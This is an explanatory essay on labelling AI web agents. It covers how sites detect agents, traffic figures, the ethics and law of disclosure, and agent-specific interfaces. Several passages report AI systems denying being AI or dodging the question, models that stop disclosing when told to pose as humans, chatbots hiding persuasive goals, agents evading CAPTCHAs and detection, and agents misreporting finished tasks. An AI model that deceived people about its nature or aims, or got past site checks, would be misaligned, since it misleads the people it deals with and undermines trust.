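# Should AI agents have their own web interface and be told apart from human users?

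## What can a website tell about who is visiting?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the company or person that runs it. If a traveller asks Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, to book a hotel room, the traveller is the principal and Meta is the operator. Muse can book the room on pages that the hotel designed for people, and the hotel may never learn that software filled in the form.

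Labelling means marking an agent as an agent, either to a website's server or to the people it deals with. People disagree about whether agents should be labelled, and about whether they should have their own way to use websites, called an agent interface, or keep using the same pages as people. Both questions depend partly on how much a website can find out about its visitors on its own.

### One request

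Suppose the traveller wants a double room in Lisbon for two nights in May. The agent opens the hotel's website in a browser. Engineers call a browser a "user agent", a term that long predates AI agents and covers any software that fetches and presents web pages for a user. The browser makes an encrypted connection to the hotel's server, the computer that holds the site, and sends a request, which is a few lines of text with the address of the page it needs. The server returns the page. The browser sends more requests of the same kind when the agent picks the dates, types a name and pays.

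Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) divides the evidence that reaches a server into what the visitor's software has to send, what it chooses to send and what the server can observe. (Cloudflare filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web and sells some of the remedies it discusses.) The software has to send an IP address, the number that tells the server where to send its reply. An IP address points to a network and a rough location, such as a home broadband line in Leeds or a data centre in Virginia. A whole office can share one address, as can many customers of a VPN, a service that relays its users' traffic through its own machines.

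The User-Agent header is a voluntary line of text that identifies the software visiting a website, but anyone can write anything in it. Anthropic's hosted browser sends a header containing "Claude-Agent/1.0", according to Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026). Malicious software can copy the header of a well-known AI service, and many agents run in an ordinary browser and send that browser's usual header.

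A cookie is a small piece of text that the hotel's server sent earlier and the browser now returns. It can show that somebody once signed in to the traveller's account on this browser, but not who or what is using the browser now. The hotel's pages can also contain scripts that record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

All of this describes a machine, a connection, an account or a pattern of movement, rather than a person. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent twelve tools, six of them AI agents, to websites they had built for the study. Among other things, they recorded the opening message of each encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods the visiting software supports and so works as a rough fingerprint of that software. Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that works inside the user's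 normal browser, produced the same three fingerprints as Chrome did when the researchers used it by hand, because the browser was the same.

### Asking, testing and watching

A hotel that would rather not serve automated visitors can start by putting a file called robots.txt on its site. The file asks named programs to stay away from some or all pages, but it cannot block them. Under the standard that defines the file, its rules "are not a form of access authorization", as Search Engine Journal points out. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that AI bots ignored the file about 30% of the time in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

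Not all of that is defiance, because operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person has asked for the page. OpenAI says in its documentation that it may not, and Perplexity takes the same position. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. TollBit's figures include these disputed cases because it counts every request for a forbidden page as a breach, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* notes.

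A robots.txt rule needs a program's name, and a site may not have one for the traveller's agent. Search Engine Journal found in October 2026 that neither Meta nor OpenAI had published a name for the browsers that their agents, Muse and Dots, use. Amazon's robots.txt file lists 99 programs but neither of these agents.

The hotel could instead set a CAPTCHA, a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Software is now good at many of these puzzles, and some bot operators pay people small sums to solve the rest. In trials by Fayolle and colleagues, two of the six agents got past every defence on the test sites, including CAPTCHAs.

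CAPTCHAs also stop visitors whom the site would welcome. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's verification checks interrupted Meta's Muse, although Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners and says it never intended this. The article adds that people on VPNs run into similar challenges. A CAPTCHA on the hotel's payment page might therefore make an honest traveller take over from their agent while letting a determined ticket tout's software through.

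Watching how visitors behave is the most promising of these methods at present. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 undergraduates book flights, shop and post in a forum on a mock website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the thing they clicked. Some agents pasted whole phrases into a form, and those that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keys. People were slower and far less regular. A classifier trained on these behaviors scored 0.9994 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting, against 0.82 for one that used only the technical properties of the browser.

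Those scores are somewhat inflated because the classifier was trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on shopping and forum posts and then tested it on flight booking, the closest of the three tasks to booking a room, the score from behaviour alone fell to 0.63. Adding the browser's properties raised it to 0.97. Behaviour alone took about three minutes of observation to give its best results, about as long as most of the agents took to finish a task. The combined method needed only about one minute. The larger problem is that operators can teach agents to type and scroll as people do, and the seven agents tested seemed to do little to imitate them.

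The detection that sites use today is weaker than the laboratory version. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked one of the seven agents, Manus, and Wang and colleagues suspect the tools succeeded only because Manus identifies itself.

Even a perfect detector would show the hotel only that software moved the pointer. The traveller could still be at the screen, watching the agent choose a room and taking over to enter the card number.

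### Crawlers, local agents and cloud agents

Much of the software that visits the hotel's site isn't acting for a traveller. A crawler fetches pages in bulk for a search index or for training data, with no particular user waiting. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* distinguishes crawlers from fetchers, which retrieve a page when someone asks an AI assistant a question, and from agents, which perform multi-step tasks. A crawler might copy every room description overnight and a fetcher might check whether the hotel has parking, but only an agent tries to book a room.

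What the hotel can detect depends heavily on where the agent runs. A local agent works in the browser on the traveller's own computer. Its requests come from the traveller's home IP address, with the traveller's cookies and an ordinary User-Agent header, so only its behaviour is likely to stand out. A cloud agent, such as Muse, uses a browser on a machine that the operator runs or rents. According to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026), the bot-protection company DataDome found that 99.3% of the Muse requests it sampled came from cloud and similar infrastructure.

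A data-centre address is a fair sign that the visitor is software, but a home address is weak evidence of a human visitor. Two of the cloud services that Fayolle and colleagues tested sent their traffic through home internet connections in the United States. Agents can also run on the user's own computer. If a Dot is blocked in the cloud, OpenAI tells the user to have it try from there. Meta tells Muse's users that when the agent browses, "it will appear as your activity".

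### How much of the traffic is agents?

Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages, according to figures that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted in June 2026. Prince had not expected bots to overtake people until 2027. Business Standard's *Bots dominate web traffic as AI reshapes online threat landscape* summarises a report by the security company Thales that put bots at 53% of traffic in 2025. DataDome's figure was far lower, with bots and AI agents making up about 26.5% of traffic on more than 75,000 customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026).

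These companies watch different sites and count different things. Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* counts only requests for HTML pages, not images and other files. A person's browser fetches many such files with each page, while a simple crawler often fetches only the page, so leaving them out probably raises the bots' share. All three companies sell protection against bots.

Hardly any of this traffic comes from agents. HUMAN Security, another firm in the same business, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025. Crawlers gathering training data made up 67.5% of the AI-driven traffic, and tools that collect pages for immediate use made up about 31.9%. Agents' share had reached 1.7% by the end of the year, according to TechRadar's *AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic*. DataDome logged nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter of 2026.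 Agent-controlled browsers made 58.2 million of them in September, less than 1% of the quarter's monthly average.

Cloudflare sometimes blurs the difference between agents and other automated traffic. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) announces that agent traffic has crossed a historic threshold, citing as evidence that more than half of all traffic is "non-human". But in its own data, 52% of crawler requests are for AI training.

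The count of agents is surely too low, since a local agent that nobody detects is counted as a person. It is also rising fast. The September total was more than four times August's, and Muse had been fully available for only nine days of that month. The number of requests is a poor measure of their importance, because an agent that books a room may load only a handful of pages, including one that takes payment. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to forms, login pages, shopping carts, payment pages and similar pages.

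### Four questions, and three things a label can say

Arguments about bots on a site like the hotel's may be about any of four issues. The first is labelling, which determines what the hotel knows about who is visiting. The second is the interface an agent uses. A labelled agent could still click through the same pages as everyone else, or it could use a separate channel. The third is permission, meaning what the agent may do on the site. The hotel might let it compare rooms but require the traveller to confirm the payment. The fourth is standing, meaning whether the agent could ever hold rights and duties in its own name, or matter morally for its own sake, instead of serving only as the traveller's instrument.

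Real disputes tend to combine these issues. When Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, it reportedly gave three reasons: Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would use its store, the agent does not identify itself, and it appears to capture and store customers' passwords. A label would address the complaint about identification but not the one about passwords. A customer's permission also does not settle what the site permits, and Amazon is already in court with Perplexity on this point over Perplexity's Comet browser.

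Cloudflare doubts that websites should aim to tell people from software. In a post, it argues that an assistant booking concert tickets is not meaningfully different from the person who would otherwise have booked them, and that sites should care about how a visitor behaves. This is persuasive when the worry is an overloaded server. It is less persuasive for a hotel that wants to know whom to call when a booking goes wrong, though knowing that the visitor is software would not help the hotel much either.

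A label can carry three separate pieces of information: that the visitor is software, who operates it, and for whom it acts. Each existing signal provides only some of this. A truthful "Claude-Agent" header shows a hotel that the visitor is software run by Anthropic, but not which traveller it is acting for. The traveller's login cookie identifies the account but not the software, so the hotel assumes that a person is using it. A signed request carries a cryptographic signature from the operator, which makes the operator's name hard to forge, and it need not reveal the traveller. The traveller may prefer to stay anonymous while the agent is comparing prices, though the hotel will need a guest's name by check-in.

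## Should an agent have to say that it is not a person?

An agent can book a room on a hotel's website without involving the staff. But suppose the traveller's flight lands at midnight, and the agent emails the hotel to ask whether someone could open the door at two in the morning. A receptionist assumes the guest wrote the email, persuades a colleague to stay late, and writes back with a friendly remark about the weather. The agent thanks the receptionist and asks for a quiet room.

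Several writers would object that the receptionist never learned that software wrote the emails, even though nobody has lost money and the traveller does need to get in. European law has required disclosure in such cases since August 2026. These writers argue that the receptionist was deceived, that someone must be held responsible, and that people lose trust when any stranger might be a machine. Their arguments support slightly different labels, and they apply much less clearly to an agent that never contacts a person.

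### The person at the other end

The argument from deception has four premises:

1. If you cause someone to hold a false belief that matters to them, and you could easily correct it, you should do so unless you have a good reason not to.
2. People who receive a fluent email or phone call usually assume that a person is behind it.
3. Whether they are dealing with a person matters to them.
4. The operator can easily correct the mistake by making the agent identify itself.

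It follows that operators should make their agents identify themselves to the people they contact. The duty falls on the operator, so the argument holds even if software cannot lie the way a person can.

How readily people assume they are dealing with a person depends on the setting. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that AI is moving out of dedicated apps, where everyone knows what they are talking to, and into phone lines and messaging services, where people have always expected a human. It also reviews evidence that readers can no longer reliably recognise AI-written text. People recognise an AI more easily in a chat window. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot, and at least 98% of every group, including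 the one that saw no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The receptionist's inbox is much more like the phone line than the chat window.

Mistaking the agent for a person may not matter much to the receptionist, since a real guest needs the door opened and the hotel would probably have agreed anyway. It would matter more if the agent had won a discount with a story about a difficult month, because the receptionist would have been sympathizing with nobody. *Disclosure By Design* lists more serious harms, such as sharing sensitive information, trusting bad advice and falling for fraud. So the more someone gives because they mistake the agent for a person, the stronger the argument from deception.

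Someone might also have a good reason not to correct the mistake. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) raises the example of an AI crisis counsellor that can help only if the caller believes it is human. This case is hard because the deception benefits the caller, although a caller who later discovered the truth might never ring a helpline again. The email to the hotel has no comparable excuse, because the deception there mainly saves the operator from adding one line of text.

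### Someone to hold responsible

Suppose the agent misreads the traveller's plans and asks the hotel to hold six rooms, five of which stay empty. When a person makes a mistake like this, the hotel can usually seek payment from that person. An agent has no money and nothing to lose, so the hotel has to find the operator or the principal instead.

Saying "I am an AI" doesn't help with that, so the Stanford group proposed a more informative label. An autonomous agent would have to produce, on demand, a cryptographic token that identifies it as artificial and names the product. If the agent can learn from its surroundings, the token would also carry a fingerprint of its ownership and training history. The group called this token a shibboleth, after the word in the Book of Judges whose pronunciation gave strangers away.

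The argument from accountability is weaker for a hotel booking, because hotels already deal with guests whom they know only by a first name and an email address, and protect themselves by taking a card number. It is stronger when an agent can do damage without paying for anything, for instance by sending a thousand hotels the same enquiry or posting false reviews. It also requires a label that makes it hard for agents to pass as people and for people to pass as agents. The Stanford group suggests that human callers might pretend to be bots to escape blame, and a rude or dishonest debt collector would have an obvious motive.

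### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) made the argument from trust in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay in The Atlantic. He compared AI systems that pass as human to forged money and called them the most dangerous artefacts in human history. Fakes can do harm as a practice even when a single one is harmless. A shopkeeper may pass on a forged note without either party losing anything, but if there are enough forgeries, everybody who uses cash has to inspect every note. Similarly, the email about the late arrival does the hotel no harm, but a receptionist who has been fooled several times may start to treat real guests with suspicion. Gausen and colleagues expect that people constantly at risk of meeting hidden AI will become suspicious by default and find this tiring.

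Dennett's main worry was political. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he thought that rich companies and governments would use counterfeit people to exploit citizens' fears and talk them into policies that made them easier to manipulate, or that people would stop paying attention. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others, and to severely punish anyone who disabled the marks that identify them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, renewed the call three years later in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

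Dennett modeled those marks on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that makes many photocopiers refuse to copy them. The analogy is imperfect because central banks print the pattern on genuine notes, whereas Dennett would have the makers of the fakes mark their own products. Large companies would probably comply because courts can reach them, but a fraudster running a freely downloadable model has no reason to. A closer equivalent of the banknote pattern would be some proof of being human that real people carry, which raises problems of its own.

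Some of the philosophers who replied at Daily Nous thought that Dennett could not consistently make this argument. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does, and on that view a good chatbot seems to be a real person. Another reader answered that Dennett never thought having beliefs was enough to make something a person. That seems right, and the argument from trust doesn't depend on a theory of mind anyway. It only requires that people behave differently towards other people and would stop doing so if they could no longer tell them from chatbots.

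In *An Uncanny Moat*, the blogger Boris the Brave (2024) worries about nearly the opposite, that people will grow too comfortable with machines. The blogger expects companies to tune chatbots to please, much as food scientists tune junk food, and people who spend their days with these "junk personalities" to lose patience with flawed humans. The blogger also fears that people will become fond of the machines, which will make it harder to judge fairly whether AI is sentient or how to regulate it.

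*An Uncanny Moat* proposes making AI impossible to confuse with a person, for example by giving it the manner of a fussy butler or an audible robotic burr. Only a handful of popular products would need to do this, since the aim is to shape what people generally associate with AI. The essay concedes that this would not stop scams. A distinctive manner has an advantage over a notice because people can't forget it halfway through a conversation. But it suits a talking companion better than an agent that writes emails. The traveller may well want the agent to write as the traveller would, and a short line at the top of the message would inform the receptionist just as well.

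### Always, or only when asked?

In *Turing's Red Flag*, Toby Walsh (2015), a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, proposed requiring designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and requiring the systems to identify themselves at the start of every interaction, even with another AI. The title refers to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh gives the example of sending a bot to buy a car, where you would want it to detect whether it was haggling with a person or with the dealer's bot.

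The Stanford group and Gausen and colleagues would both require disclosure only when someone asks. Gausen and colleagues want developers to build this behaviour into the model itself, so that it remains when another company deploys the model. A label on a chat window disappears when a company connects the same model to a phone line, but a model that honestly answers "Am I talking to a human?" works in both places. Disclosure on request also avoids interrupting role-play. Someone who has set up a conversation with a fictional detective doesn't want constant reminders that the detective is software, but can still check. Gausen and colleagues would let the system answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about its role, but never to "Are you a human?"

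This rule gives the least protection against the most convincing imitations, because people ask only if they are already suspicious. It is also rather insulting to ask a human correspondent whether they are a robot. The answer may also be false or evasive. When Walsh asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could neither confirm nor deny its existential status. The Stanford group recalls that Duplex, Google's telephone assistant, denied being a robot and claimed Irish heritage in tests by The New York Times in 2019.

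Whether current models disclose that they are AI depends heavily on their instructions. Gausen and colleagues asked models what they were in 7,000 text tests and 42,000 voice tests. Models instructed only to be a helpful assistant often disclosed that they were AI. Disclosure fell substantially when they were given a human character to play, such as a woman called Jane, and almost vanished when they were instructed never to admit to being an AI. Rates also varied considerably between providers, and between text and speech. An honest answer therefore still depends on the company that writes the instructions, and a receptionist might have reason to doubt that company.

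Whether an agent should identify itself at the start or only when asked depends on consent. The best reason to wait for a question is that some users have chosen an illusion and would like to keep it, but the receptionist has made no such choice. An agent that contacts strangers on a principal's behalf should therefore identify itself both at the start and when asked, which is a small burden. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) combine the two duties in this way. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier settings, and the system should answer truthfully whenever a person asks about its nature or seems confused about it.

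Agents may not always need to disclose what they are every time. Britain repealed its red flag law in 1896, and Walsh accepts that society might repeal the AI version once such systems are normal. If agents wrote most of the hotel's mail, the receptionist would assume that any new message came from software, and the second premise of the argument from deception would no longer hold. Guests who still wrote their own emails might then want a label showing that a person wrote them.

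### An agent that only fetches a page

If the agent sends no email and only reads the price of a double room on the hotel's website, the arguments so far give little support to labelling the visit. Nobody at the hotel deals with the agent, so nobody forms a belief about it or gives it sympathy or patience, and the visit doesn't damage trust between strangers. If the agent overloads the server, the hotel has good reason to want the operator's name, but the same is true of any badly written program.

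A possible exception is an agent whose operator deliberately disguises it as an ordinary browser. The hotel may count its visitors, and a business that sells advertising may charge for them, on the assumption that they are people. The disguise therefore creates a false record that someone will later rely on. This is a kind of deception, but it is the disguise that makes it wrong. An agent that really does run in Chrome and sends Chrome's usual User-Agent header has told the hotel nothing false.

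Walsh's rule does not clearly cover an agent's dealings with a website. It applies to any interaction with "another agent", including an artificial one, but a server that returns requested pages hardly has the freedom to act that Walsh has in mind. The Stanford rule is broader because any agent, human or otherwise, may ask the question. A website arguably asks it by showing a box marked "I'm not a robot". An agent that ticks the box gives a false answer to a direct question, even if no employee reads it.

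Many cases fall between reading a web page and sending an email. The booking form might have a space for special requests, and the receptionist will read whatever the agent writes there. The agent might post a review that hundreds of future guests will read as the opinion of someone who slept in the room. The ethical argument applies when a person reads or answers what the agent wrote, which can happen on a web page as easily as in an inbox. A site that wants to recognise agents that only read its pages needs a different justification, such as its right to set terms for the use of its property.

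### What happens when people are told

If people behaved the same way whether or not they knew they were talking to an AI, it would be harder to argue that knowing matters to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in the last week of July 2026. They assigned each participant one of 60 policy issues, measured their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and had them chat with a bot for two to six turns. They instructed the bot to argue for one side with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. About a third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The rest saw the same label and the bot's instructions.

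Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers could statistically rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. When people could read the instructions, the shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points.

The label's failure is weaker evidence against labelling than it sounds, because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The experiment shows that telling people something they already know has no effect. It didn't test how a label would affect someone who doesn't know, such as the receptionist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a more direct 2025 test by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. They also cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues, which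 found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This isn't especially worrying in itself, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine makes it.

An older result seems to point the other way. In a large experiment on AI sales by Luo and colleagues (2019), disclosing that the seller was an AI cut purchase rates by more than 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). The figure is too old to predict how customers would react now that so many of them use chatbots. Still, the two findings may be compatible, because a label might help people avoid an argument with an AI even if it does little to weaken the argument itself. The UK experiment could not measure whether a label makes people leave, since participants had to complete at least two rounds of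 chat before they could go on.

People seem to benefit more from learning what the machine is trying to do. In the UK experiment, seeing the chatbot's instructions put people on guard. Knowing who was behind it was evidently not enough, since everyone had been told that it came from a campaign promoting the policy. The instructions contained the bot's goal, its method and an order to hide the goal, and the study can't separate the effects of these. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a simpler approach, a general warning before people talked to a persuasive AI. Its second study added a group that also learned that AI's particular motives. As the title indicates, a warning gave some protection.

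*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from two shopping experiments with 2,012 people and five leading models, some of which steered shoppers towards sponsored products. One group saw explicit labels like those that online shops already use. When the researchers later explained that the experiment was about manipulation, the sales rate in this group fell by 5 percentage points, almost exactly as much as among shoppers who had seen no disclosure. The labels had apparently not made shoppers aware of the manipulation. A hotel employee bargaining with an agent might similarly learn more from "I have been told to get the lowest price" than from "I am an AI", although a human guest would rarely disclose such a goal.

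### Tools, privacy and honest agents

The objection that an agent is only a tool holds when the traveller reads its draft and presses send, because the receptionist is then corresponding with the traveller. Nobody expects the traveller to announce that a spelling checker corrected the email or that an app translated it, and Cloudflare's argument about the assistant that books concert tickets rests on the same idea. The objection fails when the agent reads the receptionist's answer and replies while the traveller is asleep on the plane, because no person is taking part on that side. The European Commission draws a similar line. It exempts text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent, but the mere possibility of human review isn't enough. Some cases will remain hard to classify, such as an employee who supervises several chatbots at once and occasionally rewrites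 a sentence.

Labels may also expose the user. A traveller might rely on an agent because a disability makes websites difficult to use, and might not want every hotel to know. A shop that recognised agents could offer them worse prices. Walsh saw a similar problem with self-driving cars, which should identify themselves to other drivers without compromising their passengers' privacy. An agent asking about parking can say that it is software without naming the traveller, just as a broker can make enquiries for an anonymous client. The label would still reveal that the traveller uses an agent.

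The most serious objection is that labelling puts honest agents at a disadvantage. If customers leave a seller that admits to being an AI, a seller that keeps quiet gets their business. Websites create the same incentive. In the detection study described earlier, the only agent that Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked was one that identifies itself. Being open about motives also hurt the campaign in the UK experiment. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions rated the chatbot about five points colder, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the campaign that hid its instructions avoided these reactions.

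Part of the reply is that sellers won some of the lost business unfairly. If customers would have refused to buy had they known they were dealing with a machine, the seller was profiting from their mistake, which is wrong according to the argument from deception. This reply is less convincing if they refuse out of prejudice against a machine that would have served them well. The Stanford group expects disclosure to create pressure to keep AI out of certain jobs and perhaps to make human service a mark of luxury, but it also thinks some people will come to prefer software that never loses its temper.

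A general legal duty to disclose would put honest companies on an equal footing with their competitors, provided that regulators could catch those who ignored it. It would not stop criminals, but companies still have to put their real names on invoices even though fraudsters use false ones. Once honest agents label themselves, though, people may start to treat an unlabelled message as proof of a human sender, and scammers could exploit that.

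### What the law requires

California was the first American state to pass a law on the subject. Its bot law took effect on 1 July 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot does not break the law. The traveller's agent would not break it either, because its emails about the late arrival were true and it was not selling anything or seeking a vote.

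The law could conceivably cover an agent that lied to a shop's website to bring about a sale because, as an analysis by the California Assembly notes, "person" includes companies. It does not cover an agent that fills in a booking form truthfully, even if the hotel's owner mistakes it for a person. Members of the Assembly introduced AB 410, a bill to amend the law, in February 2025, and LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB410* (2025) lists committee action on it up to July of that year.

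The European Union's AI Act goes much further. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting with an AI. The EU published an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Companies that break those duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the industry federation FEDIL.

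The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, but the European Commission's guidelines apply the Act to agents directly. Meta, rather than the traveller, would have to make sure that Muse identifies itself to the receptionist. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will meet a person, it should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such a meeting is reasonably likely. Disclosure isn't required when it is obvious that the agent is an AI, but the Commission wants almost no doubt to remain, and people's general knowledge that such systems exist isn't enough. The Commission also rejects vague descriptions such as "assistant" and notices that appear only in the terms and conditions.

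The guidelines add that an agent should disclose who it is acting for. This serves accountability, but it is in tension with the privacy of a traveller who only wants to ask about parking. It also seems to go beyond Article 50(1), which is about disclosing that the other party is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on text, images, sound and video that their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (European Commission, 2026). This duty covers the text of the agent's email but not the agent's visit to the hotel's website, because the Commission excludes web requests and browser actions that people are not meant to see.

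| Rule | Does it protect people in conversation? | Does it inform websites? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing red flag (proposal) | Yes, from the start | Only if the site's own software counts as autonomous |
| Shibboleth rule (proposal) | Yes, if they ask | Yes, if the site asks |
| California's bot law | Only against deception over sales and votes | Hardly ever |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless the AI is obvious | No, unless a person is involved |
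| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Indirectly, if they check the marks | No |

A company can't meet its duty to the receptionist by labelling the agent's web traffic. The Commission considers machine-readable marks insufficient on their own if the person can't see them at the time, so a signed request would identify the agent to the hotel's server but leave the receptionist uninformed. A line at the top of the email tells the receptionist everything that Article 50(1) requires, but the hotel's server may still record the agent as a human visitor using an ordinary browser.

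## What would agents gain from an interface of their own?

The hotel's booking page consists of photographs, a calendar and a form, all designed for people who can see the page and use a mouse. An agent can use it too, but its software first has to turn the page into something an AI model can read. Some researchers think websites should make this step unnecessary by giving agents their own interface. Much of their case dates from 2025, when agents were far worse at using ordinary pages than they are now, and parts of it are out of date.

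### How an agent reads a page

Some agents work from screenshots. The model picks a point on the image, and the agent's software clicks there. Anthropic's and Google's computer-use models do this, according to *WebFovea* (2026), a study of such agents. Other agents read the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of every heading, field and button that the browser builds from the page's code. The agent's software converts the tree into a numbered list, so the model can answer with something like "click item 14". Some agents read a shorter version, the accessibility tree, which browsers compile for the screen readers that blind people use. It gives each control's role and name, such as "button: Book now", and omits most of the layout.

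A screenshot shows only what is visible at that moment. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out that it leaves out the options in a closed drop-down menu. This may explain one result in nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), a test of agents on eight websites. When asked to list the services that a studio offered, agents using only screenshots failed in all 15 attempts, while agents that read the page's code or accessibility tree succeeded in all 12.

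The DOM includes the closed menu, but also styling, server identifiers and much else that the traveller's agent doesn't need. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) notes that a complete copy often exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. The DOM also contains little information about what a photograph shows, so an agent that reads nothing else may not notice that the room looks onto a car park. The accessibility tree is much shorter, but it depends on the site's developers labelling things properly. If they built the calendar out of unlabelled boxes, the agent will have the same trouble choosing a date as a blind guest.

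The best way for agents to read web pages varies from test to test. In *WebPageBench* (2026), one model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored between 0.74 and 0.76 when it worked from page code and 0.48 when it worked from screenshots. Screenshot agents also failed to report between one in nine and one in four of the tasks they had completed, which could lead to duplicate bookings if an agent tries again. In nekuda's test, by contrast, the agents using screenshots succeeded more often (86% to 91% of the time) than the one using only the accessibility tree (84%). An agent that read both the DOM and screenshots reached 94%.

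### The case for an Agentic Web Interface

Lù and colleagues at McGill University and the Mila institute in Quebec think the problem lies in the pages rather than the agents. Pages built for people give a model either too much information or too little. Researchers can write software to tidy up a page, but these fixes seldom work across many sites, and a site can break them by rewriting its code, even if the page looks the same. An API, which lets programs call a site's functions directly, avoids the clutter. But most APIs offer far fewer actions than the page does, because developers made them for other developers, so the agent often has to use the page anyway. They conclude that sites need a new kind of interface, which they call an Agentic Web Interface.

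Lù and colleagues offer six principles rather than a detailed design, because they want researchers, site developers and users to work that out together. The principles might apply to the hotel as follows.

| Principle | What it could mean for the hotel |
|---|---|
| Standardised | The same action finds a room on every hotel's site |
| Human-centric | The traveller can pause the agent and change the dates halfway |
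| Safe | The agent cannot read the card number, and must ask before it cancels a booking |
| Optimal representations | The agent receives room types and prices, and small photographs if it asks for them |
| Efficient to host | Visits by agents do not add to the site's total computing load |
| Developer-friendly | The hotel's web team can add the interface without rebuilding the booking system |

They also suggest a queue for agents. The hotel would limit how many agents could use its site at once, and the rest would wait for a place. People could then use the site at normal speed even if thousands of agents looked for rooms on the same morning. The hotel could also spread the agents' visits across the day.

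The queue is attractive to the hotel, but it gives agents a reason to avoid the interface. In nekuda's test, agents with their own interface typically finished 14 to 38 seconds sooner than agents on the human page. A one-minute wait would cancel that gain, so an agent trying to get the last room in Lisbon would do better to use the human page. The hotel could stop it only by detecting it there, which sites still find difficult.

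### What a $40 task costs now

Lù and colleagues illustrate the waste with a sum. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. A page's DOM can exceed a million tokens. If an agent reads a page of that size at each of 20 steps, and the company charges $2 per million tokens, the task costs

1,000,000 tokens × 20 steps × $2 per million = $40.

Suppose the hotel sent only the rooms, dates and prices, in 5,000 tokens. (This page size is illustrative, not a measurement.) The same 20 steps would cost

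5,000 tokens × 20 steps × $2 per million = $0.20.

The structured page is 200 times cheaper because it is 200 times shorter.

Real tasks cost far less than $40, because agents rarely read the whole DOM. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), agents shopped in four simulated online stores. Those that read the stores' ordinary pages through the accessibility tree averaged 23 steps, about 241,000 tokens and $0.52 per task. That is roughly 10,000 tokens a step, a hundredth of the number in the example page, at almost the same price per token.

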